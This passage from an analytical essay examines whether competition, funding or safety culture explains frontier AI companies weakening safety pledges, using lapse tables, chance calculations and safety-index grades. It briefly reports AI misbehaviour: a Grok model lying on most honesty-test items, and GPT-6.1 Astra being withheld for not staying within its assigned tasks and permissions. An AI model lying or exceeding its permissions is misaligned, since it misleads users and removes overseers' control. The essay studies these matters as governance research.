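| Every relevant rival can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Requirements stay the same | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| The company has a clear lead | Requirements stay the same | Must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
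| A rival adopts a much better safeguard at a manageable cost | Requirements stay the same | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Anthropic's duties to delay don't cover the case in the theory of racing, where the company has close rivals and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic must match its rivals only if *all* those that have highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make strong safety arguments. If there were four such rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four would meet it is only 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each rival before the duty applies. It acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

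The policy restricts how Anthropic may use marginal risk as a defence. If Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both explicitly approve the decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. OpenAI's section 4.3 does not similarly require board approval, although a board committee oversees decisions under its framework. Anthropic's policy, however, does not require the company to remain more protective than the rival it cites.

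### Changes after February

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, kept all three commitments in Appendix A. Anthropic had added in April that these commitments don't prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It called this a clarification. The addition gives outsiders some reason to expect caution, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

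A change to the definition of "highly capable" may matter more, because the two duties to delay apply only to models that meet it. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much.

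This second comparison can delay the duties. Suppose AI tools double the speed of progress, but other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, halve it. Progress then continues at its old rate, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it intends the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may not lead to that. In November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Those findings alone don't show whether progress was also twice as fast as the historical rate.

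The revision shows that a company can change the effect of a competitor clause without editing the clause. The revision isn't clearly a lapse, because the old definition was ambiguous and Anthropic had published its reasons for changing it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the weakening of pause pledges

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a particular rival to have done anything dangerous.

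Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic scenario. A rival's earlier release could therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold, because people could already get the same help elsewhere, and Meta would not need an exception. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, but OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by using the fixed 2021 baseline.

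In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that four developers had weakened or voided pledges to pause. These companies behaved alike despite having different managers, so consensus, in Kelley's sense, is higher, which gives the situational explanation some support.

But the four cases are weaker evidence than four independent decisions would be, because developers read and borrow from one another's policies. OpenAI's framework borrows from Meta, and OpenAI also acknowledges in it that its reports on capabilities and safeguards follow Anthropic's policy. Once one respected company has dropped or qualified a pledge, its rivals can do the same with less embarrassment. The first change might reflect pressure or culture, while the later ones might partly reflect imitation. An investigator would need the dates and drafts of each change to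 tell which. The pledges also differed in strength from the start, and a company that had never promised to pause couldn't be included in the count.

### What else was happening in February 2026

Competition was only one of the circumstances in which Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The company had a new funding round that month, and the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum over its limits on military use. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review*, a report on the rewrite, mentioned this tension with defence officials. Federal policy had also turned against strict AI rules, so Anthropic had less reason to expect a law that would hold its rivals to the same standard.

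The ultimatum is probably the weakest of these explanations. The dispute concerned what a customer could do with Anthropic's models, and removing a pledge to pause wouldn't have resolved it. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the company must have started work on Version 3.0 well before the final confrontation. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that came with a new system of safety roadmaps and risk reports, and the first risk report appeared the same month.

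The funding round is a more plausible influence. Investors who pay for growth have a reason to dislike a promise that could stop it, and managers would know this without being told. However, there seems to be no public evidence that investors asked for the change. Federal policy fits Anthropic's own argument best, because a company that expects no common rule must assume its rivals will remain free to continue.

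Another possible cause of the rewrite is the growing capability of Anthropic's models. Two weeks earlier, the company reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already begun writing reports on these risks without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, which is evidence against the suspicion that it changed its rules simply to avoid the work.

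The old rules did create a bad incentive, though. The requirements became stricter when the company itself declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so the harder the next safeguards were to build, the more it would gain by finding that the model had not quite crossed. A firm with no rivals would feel some of this pressure, because pausing to build safeguards would delay its revenue and research. A close rival makes the pause much more damaging. Rising capability could be a confounder, meaning that it affects both competition and whether companies keep their safety commitments. More capable models come closer to the thresholds, and they may also intensify competition by attracting customers and investors.

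These explanations can all be partly true. Funding, federal policy and approaching thresholds are possible causes other than rivalry, but they are also circumstances, so they still support a situational explanation rather than one based on safety culture. A cultural explanation needs different evidence, such as evidence that Anthropic had other ways to respond and chose the one that required it to give up the least.

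### A company's explanation of itself

When a company blames competition for weakening a promise, it also excuses itself. A careful company under severe pressure would give this explanation, and so would a careless one that wanted to look careful. Suppose 90% of such careful companies and 80% of such careless ones would blame competition. If an observer initially thinks the two types equally likely, hearing the explanation raises the probability that the company is careful from 50% to only 53%.

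The explanation is more informative if the company accepts constraints that a careless one would avoid. A company that objects only to being careful *alone* should be willing to promise caution whenever its rivals are careful too. Anthropic made such a promise in Appendix A. It also promised to delay if it had a clear lead, when the excuse of competition would be weakest. These promises are some evidence that its stated reason is sincere, but the evidence is limited because the conditions may never arise and Anthropic decides whether they have. If it gained a clear lead with a highly capable model and carried on without making its safety case, the situational explanation would be much less convincing.

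Another test is whether a company supports binding rules. Williams and Freund had argued that a company with Anthropic's reasons should push harder for regulation, and by autumn Anthropic was doing more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap included a planned policy framework on the speed of AI development. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

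Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but according to The Straits Times, Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and said that it might lengthen it. A company held back by competition would behave this way, promising something alone and more if others joined. But a company that found the longer wait inconvenient and expected that Congress would never impose it might do the same. Anthropic also made other delays that autumn without waiting for its rivals, which shows that the February argument didn't rule out all unilateral caution.

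Amodei says that competition can also raise standards. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure toward lower standards is "very real", and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would be strong evidence against the cultural explanation if outsiders could check each case.

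Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that hiring can spread good practices but disputes the larger argument. He says Anthropic races toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead on safety, and that this encourages others to race. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the method still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

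This disagreement affects how much of the competitive pressure Anthropic can treat as external. If Anthropic could have influenced the industry almost as well from second place, it had less need to compete for the lead, and it helped create the competition it cites in defence of version 3.0. Its decision is easier to defend if leading makes a large difference. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little real choice.

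### How the clauses distort a count of lapses

A competitor clause can turn what would have been a breach into compliance. Suppose two developers both require safeguards at level 10, but only one has a competitor clause. A rival releases a model with safeguards at level 4, and both developers cut theirs to 6. Only the developer without the clause has broken a commitment, because the other met its clause's conditions. A researcher who counted breaches would conclude that the developer without the clause was less trustworthy, although both did the same thing and exposed the public to the same risk.

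Ordinary revisions have a similar effect. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. The new version clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months, because the company thought rushing made the tests worse. That reason may well be good, and the delay was trivial. But an evaluation that took the same time would be almost three months early under the new rule, so a count of missed deadlines would show an improvement even if the company worked no faster.

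The distortion is worse for competitor clauses because they excuse conduct when rivals act, which is when the situational explanation predicts lapses. Suppose a company cuts its safeguards in six of ten periods when a rival has released a dangerous model, and in two of ten quiet periods. It lapses three times as often under pressure. But if a competitor clause excuses five of the six cuts made under pressure, only one is recorded as a breach, compared with two in the quiet periods. The company would then appear to lapse less often under pressure, and a researcher might blame its culture for a pattern that competition had produced.

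An investigator can reduce this problem by comparing the safeguards a company actually used with both the earliest promise that covered the case and the rules in force at the time. If a company adds a clause that permits weaker safeguards, the investigator should count that as one lapse, dated to the clause's adoption. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, and Anthropic removed its general pledge in February 2026, so those would be the dates of their lapses. If a company later uses its clause, the investigator should record that as a separate event, even though the company has complied with its rules, and should measure competitive pressure on both dates.

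## Do lapses follow rival launches and funding needs?

If competition drives lapses, companies should lapse more often just before or after a rival launches a strong model. If money drives them, companies should lapse more often when they need investors. The table in this section lists twelve reported lapses from 2023 to 2026, each with the nearest rival launch and funding event. It includes disputed cases because very few lapses would remain without them.

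In the earliest case, in July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its existing computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the promise.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a safety report, and published one about three weeks later. It had described the release as experimental and said the card would follow. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini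 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

The latest case involves OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which California's SB 53 obliges the company to follow. In the framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident it complies with the law. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, but The Midas Project points out that this framework doesn't cover loss of control.

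The launch column gives the last major new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google before each lapse, leaving out the company's own models.

| Date | Commitment | What happened | Nearest earlier rival launch | Nearest funding event | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI: 20% of computing power for Superalignment | Team reportedly never got it | No single date | No single date | None on timing |
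| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI: test models before release | GPT-4o tests squeezed into about a week | Claude 3, 70 days before | Employee share sale, about 3 months before | Good for rivalry: several insiders, though OpenAI denies it |
| 25 March 2025 | Google: report on each significant release | Gemini 2.5 Pro card about 3 weeks late | GPT-4.5, 26 days before | None, since Google pays from profits | Timing only |
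| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI: report on each significant release | No report for GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 days before | $40 billion round, 14 days before | Timing only |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI: test models before release | Some o3 testers reportedly had under a week | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days before | Same round, 16 days before | Moderate for rivalry: anonymous testers |
| 10 May 2025 | xAI: final safety framework by this date | Published on 20 August | o3, 24 days before | $10 billion raised, 7 weeks after | None |
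| 9 July 2025 | xAI: openness about safety work | No safety report for Grok 4 at launch | Claude Opus 4, 48 days before | Same $10 billion, 8 days before | Timing only |
| Late August 2025 | xAI: no model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Grok Code Fast 1 lied 71.9% of the time | GPT-5, about 3 weeks before | Same $10 billion, about 8 weeks before | None |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI: extra safeguards for High cyber models | GPT-5.3-Codex lacked some, critics say | Claude Opus 4.6, same day | New round, about 3 weeks after | Timing only |
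| 12 February 2026 | Google: new evaluations after large gains | Deep Think relied on old ones, critics say | Claude Opus 4.6, 7 days before | None | Timing only |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Promise dropped | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 days before | New round, 12 days before | Company blames rivals in general, not this launch |
| June to September 2026 | OpenAI: risk tiers for each new model | None published for three releases | Differs by release | Differs by release | None |

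The gap between a rival's launch and a lapse depends on which launches count. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an update of its V3 model on 24 March 2025. If that update counts, the gap before Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks from 26 days to one. An investigator who chose the launches after seeing the lapses could make almost any lapse look like a reaction to a rival.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

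The best evidence that a rival set a company's schedule concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI unveiled on 13 May 2024. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, interviewed current and former employees and others who knew the company's operations. These sources said OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features and preview a model similar to GPT-4o at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI scheduled its unveiling for the day before to draw attention away from Google.

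According to one source, the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date couldn't change. That is some evidence of distinctiveness in Kelley's sense, because the same manager gave a different answer when a rival's event was approaching. But OpenAI also more than doubled its staff in the year after November 2023, and many of the new employees came from commercial fields, so Murati may have faced stronger internal opposition too.

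It is clearer why OpenAI hurried than whether it broke a promise. It had promised the White House that it would test its models, but not for any particular number of days. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said its evaluations took a single week. He thought this was enough, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested.

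These preparations suggest that OpenAI cared at least somewhat about the results. But it invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and Kahn and colleagues report that the tests were not entirely finished or verified at launch. The safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release. One source said a researcher later found that the model might be a "high" risk for persuasion, a rating that would have barred its release under OpenAI's rules at the time. OpenAI attributed the higher rating to a flaw in the later tests. It also denied that rivals affect its launch schedule, which it said depends only on its own safety and readiness processes.

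Lawsuits have since repeated the claim about Google. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported on a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The suit alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the deadline earlier to compete with Google, which made proper safety testing impossible. A Tech Justice Law Project press release about a group of later suits also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week to beat Google's Gemini. These are one side's allegations, and they rest partly on the same evidence, since the press release cites the "squeezed" remark that the Post had already published. Internal messages about why OpenAI chose the date would be much stronger evidence, and the lawsuits might uncover them.

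### Testing time before o3

In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models described a decline in the time allowed for testing. TechBriefly (2025) reports that they had six months to review GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that the schedule for o3, a reasoning model, allowed less than a week. One tester said that safety testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. TechBriefly attributes the rush to OpenAI's desire to stay ahead of competitors such as DeepSeek.

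Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, disagreed that less time meant worse testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes him as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". This is plausible, because software can run thousands of test questions overnight. But the testers said they had found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. The disagreement is about whether automated tests can find in days what took skilled people months. OpenAI could check by giving outside testers several months with a model that has passed its automated tests, and counting the worrying capabilities they find.

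Competition became more intense between the two models' releases. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score, for about a year. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If OpenAI had held back a leading model for six months of testing in 2025, the lead would typically have changed three or four times before the launch.

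OpenAI's staff changed over the same period. Kahn and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that nearly half of its safety researchers had resigned in the previous six months. A company with fewer safety researchers might test less even without pressure from rivals. But some of the researchers may have left because of how OpenAI responded to competition, in which case their departures would partly be an effect of competition.

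### Reports that arrive late or not at all

For GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the xAI cases, no witness or document seems to connect the lapse with a particular rival. Competition also affects reporting less directly than testing, because another month of testing delays a launch by a month, while writing up finished tests takes mostly staff time. xAI could have met its 10 May deadline without delaying any product. Competition may still have mattered if the people who should have written the document were busy with the next model, but that explanation would fit nearly any week at a company that launches often.

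Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, a defence similar to those OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 and xAI gave for Grok Code Fast 1. Each company treated its model as one the promise did not cover. Competition gives a company a motive to look for such exemptions, but so does a lack of interest in the promise.

Competitive pressure explains the missing risk tiers least well. After a company has evaluated a model, assigning it a tier from one to three shouldn't delay the launch much, and OpenAI left the tiers out at three releases over several months. This suggests a lasting cause inside the company, though not necessarily a weak safety culture. OpenAI told Forlini that its newer framework explains how its existing practices align with legal requirements, so its lawyers may believe that the company doesn't have to publish the tiers.

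### How many lapses would fall near a launch by chance

Rivals launch so often that even lapses on random days would often come soon after a launch. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the lead changed on 17 dates from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026. The 15-day periods that begin on these dates don't overlap, so they cover 255 of the 846 days from the first date to the end of the last period, or about 30%.

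If ten lapses happened on random days, an average of three would fall inside these periods. The chance of at least five falling inside is about 15%, and the chance of at least six is 4.8%. At least six of the ten would therefore have to fall inside to meet the usual standard, which accepts a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

A company can also react to a launch that it expects, so an investigator might count the 14 days on either side of each date. Those longer periods overlap slightly and cover 479 of 860 days, or about 56%. If ten lapses happened at random, eight or more would fall inside these periods 11% of the time, and nine or more 2.6% of the time. The test would therefore require at least nine of ten lapses to fall within two weeks of a change in the lead, even though eight would sound impressive.

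Ten of the lapses in the table have a single date or nearly so. Three of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Anthropic's rewrite, came within 15 days after a rival's launch. Chance would produce about three if 30% of days fell within 15 days after a launch in the table. The actual share is probably somewhat different, because not every model in the table set a record. All three lapses also happened in the same three weeks. The GPT-4o lapse has the best witnesses, but it isn't among the three because OpenAI was anticipating Google's event and the previous launch in the table had come 70 days earlier.

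This calculation simplifies in several ways:

- It treats every change in the lead as pressure on every company. When OpenAI takes the lead, the pressure falls on Google and Anthropic. Separate periods for each company would cover fewer days, so fewer lapses would have to fall inside them.
- It treats lapses as independent. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, published its competitor clause and released o3 on three consecutive days in April 2025, and a single cause could explain all three.
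- It counts only models that topped one index. A cheap model that never leads can still take customers, and DeepSeek's models worried American companies for this reason.
- The dates can be slightly wrong. The first is 29 February 2024, for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic launched publicly on 4 March.

The test is also weak with so few cases. Even if competition doubled the share of lapses inside the 15-day periods, from 30% to 60%, a set of ten lapses would have at least the required six inside them only 63% of the time. The three in the table therefore don't rule out an effect of competition either.

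### Comparing launches with launches

Random days are the wrong baseline for lapses because many commitments fall due when a company launches its own model. The company has to finish its tests by then and is supposed to publish its report at about the same time. Companies' launches also cluster. Between 5 and 19 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Google released the Deep Think update and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rivalry may explain some of this clustering, but companies also get new chips at similar times and adopt the same research advances. A lapse at launch will therefore often be close to a rival's launch even if the rival had no influence on it.

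A hypothetical company launches 24 models, 16 of them within two weeks after a rival's launch. It breaks a promise at one launch in four whatever its rivals do, so four of its six lapses follow a rival's launch. That is two-thirds of its lapses, the same as the share of its launches that follow a rival's. Comparing it instead with the 30% of calendar days that fall within two weeks after a rival's launch would make competition appear to have a strong effect. If the company had lapsed at six of the 16 launches that followed a rival's and one of the other eight, the rates would be 38% and 13%, and competition would be a more plausible cause.

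We therefore need to compare the same company's launches under high and low pressure, including those where it kept its promises, which a table of lapses leaves out. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that alarmed American investors. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, three days after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI published safety reports for both, but not for GPT-4.1, which it released 20 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these three cases, OpenAI kept its promise when the rival's launch was more recent, the opposite of what we would expect if recent rival launches caused lapses. Three launches are far too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4.1 also differed in that OpenAI at first sold it only to developers.

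No published study appears to have tested statistically whether lapses become more likely after a rival's launch or when a company needs money. The existing scorecards measure only the companies' conduct. Wang and colleagues score companies on indicators such as whether they report the results of adversarial testing. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A researcher could use such scores as the outcome, but would have to add the date of each launch and a record of the pressure on the company at the time.

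### The case that money drives lapses

OpenAI's launch of o1, a reasoning model, is the clearest reported example of investors influencing a release. In September 2024 the company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. It was earning billions of dollars a year from its models but also losing billions. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed for a quick release largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Many of Murati's teams thought the model wasn't ready, but management overruled them. The team that makes a model's answers safer and more helpful normally finishes before a launch, but it was still working on o1 weeks afterwards.

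OpenAI replied with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, who said that o1 had gone through rigorous evaluations and that the company had released it safely. The case isn't in the table because no specific broken promise is evident. It is evidence that a funding round can speed up a launch, which is only one step toward a lapse. The two pressures are also hard to separate here, since OpenAI needed investors that month and they wanted proof that it was beating its rivals.

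A more general version of the argument concerns dependence on outside money. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for training runs that cost billions, would not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to promote safety would then have to act like one that maximizes profit, or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

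Large contracts could add to this pressure. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing capacity over eight years. A company with fixed payments of that size needs revenue on a schedule, whether or not its next model is ready. Share sales may also put pressure on staff, because employees who expect to sell at a high price have a personal reason to avoid bad news or a delayed launch beforehand. However, no witness seems to have tied any lapse in the table to a share sale.

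The timing of the funding rounds gives this case only limited support. A company has most reason to impress investors before they commit their money, but OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 about two weeks after it announced its $40 billion round, xAI released Grok 4 eight days after raising $10 billion, and Anthropic rewrote its policy 12 days after announcing a new round. Only GPT-5.3-Codex came shortly before an announcement. Still, investors may have attached conditions to the money, and OpenAI's 2025 round depended partly on a corporate restructuring. Frontier developers also raise money so often that a lapse close to a funding round proves as little as one close to a rival's launch. A company that raises money twice a year and takes three months to negotiate each round would be negotiating for half the year.

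Google and Meta provide a better test because they don't need outside investors and pay for their AI work largely from the profits of other businesses. Axios lists both among the four developers with weakened pause pledges, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The two Google cases in the table also resemble those of companies that depend on investors. A shortage of money therefore can't be the common cause of all these changes. Competition could be, since all four companies face it, but so could a shared culture or imitation. Shareholders can also press a profitable company to grow, so this comparison counts against an urgent need for cash more than against financial motives in general.

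### The case that caution pays

The need for money could also help developers keep their promises if customers, insurers or investors reward careful companies. Anthropic offers some support for this view. It ranked first in the July 2026 index, though with only a C+, and its reputation for safety hasn't prevented it from attracting investors. It expects to become a public company, and KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will probably be among the most valuable in the world.

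It is less clear that investors are paying for Anthropic's reputation for safety. They may be paying for its revenue and would have paid as much without its safety work. KBC also reports that the company's prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers, will warn that AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning shows that Anthropic is willing to tell investors about the danger, but companies selling shares in the United States must disclose serious risks, and doing so helps protect them if shareholders later sue. Once the shares trade publicly, researchers could measure whether the price falls after a lapse and whether it falls more when the lapse concerns a catastrophic risk.

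A company can also accept a commercial loss. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks and permissions it had been given. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If the need for revenue always took priority over safety, OpenAI would have released it, though the company may also have expected a faulty model to drive away customers.

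Insurers could reward caution more systematically. Trout explains that an insurer can charge careful companies lower premiums, refuse to cover careless ones, or make coverage depend on specified safety practices. It can also pay for safety research and share the results with all its clients. But insurance weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. It therefore helps only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. Trout gives examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to meet requirements superficially and hide information.

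Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. He favors a specialized insurer that covers only catastrophic risks and is ideally owned by the developers it insures. He doesn't expect one to form without a legal mandate. Insurance could therefore reward developers for keeping safety commitments in the future, but it probably explains little about their conduct so far.

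For now, legal penalties add little to the cost of a lapse. Forlini reports that the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Even a very small advantage from launching earlier would outweigh that fine. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could prove much more expensive. If the families win, companies will have to consider possible damages when deciding whether to shorten tests to launch ahead of a rival.

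## What is the evidence that the cause lies inside the company?

If safety culture drives lapses, companies in the same market should treat similar promises differently, year after year, and people who have worked at them should be able to describe the difference. Some lapses should also happen when no rival is about to launch. There is evidence for each of these predictions, though competitive pressure could also explain much of it.

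### Sixteen companies and the same eight promises

Sixteen companies made the White House commitments, so the companies can be roughly compared. Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 indicators and searched each company's publications, up to the end of 2024, for proof that it had met each one. A company got one point for an indicator if it had published enough documentation. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the team then settled the rest.

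The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The first group had two more months to publish, but the second still had more than fifteen months, so time probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's business practices better.

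These results are evidence against the simplest situational explanation, that the companies under the most competitive pressure keep the fewest promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete at the frontier, yet they had the three highest scores. But Inflection, which was in the first group to sign, scored only 36.7%. The other six companies in that group averaged 74.4%, and they are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. In this sample, the early signers, the forum's members and the large AI companies are therefore nearly the same companies, so any of these traits could explain the high scores.

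The scores are also a less reliable measure of what companies did than they seem. Apart from public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of their actions, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, and some of them may have had good security they chose not to describe. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

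The indicator closest to safety climate is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which requires naming such a team and documenting that it has adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI and Anthropic failed despite having the two highest totals, so a high total is weak evidence of a strong culture. OpenAI also accounts for six of the twelve lapses dated earlier, partly because it promises and publishes a lot, which gives outsiders more to check.

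### Grades over four editions

We need more than one set of scores to tell whether differences between companies last. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index*, one in 2024, two in 2025 and the latest in 2026. Independent reviewers read evidence about each company and give letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers (an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0) and averages. The first edition graded six companies, and the table gives their overall scores in all four editions.

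| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The same three companies have topped the ranking in all four editions. Anthropic has always come first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which swapped places after the first edition. If the reviewers had ranked the six companies at random each time, the chance of the same three coming top every time would be 1 in 8,000. The order of the other three has changed with each edition. In December 2025 only 0.07 points separated them, according to the Future of Life Institute, so their order then meant very little.

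The 1 in 8,000 figure rules out pure chance, but it doesn't show that culture produced the ranking. The editions aren't independent. In July 2026 the institute reused 35 of its 37 indicators and kept most of its reviewers, who may have carried their earlier impressions forward. Other stable traits of the companies, such as their size and how much they publish, could also explain the ranking.

Disclosure seems to affect a company's score a great deal. The institute sends each company a survey of 35 questions, and the five companies that answered in 2026 took the top five places among the nine it graded. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell by almost half. Answering a survey doesn't delay a launch, so refusing may reflect a company's attitude. But it also leaves reviewers with less evidence about what the company does in its laboratories.

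Openness can also attract criticism that a more secretive company would escape. OpenAI was the only company to explain how external testing relates to its own use of new models. It acknowledged that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticized the delay. Other developers may do the same or worse without disclosing it.

The Future of Life Institute accepts that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its assessment of how companies treat staff who raise concerns comes closer to measuring that culture. Reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba hadn't lived up to their whistleblowing policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticize the company. They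 also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive at OpenAI. OpenAI has said her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she raised.
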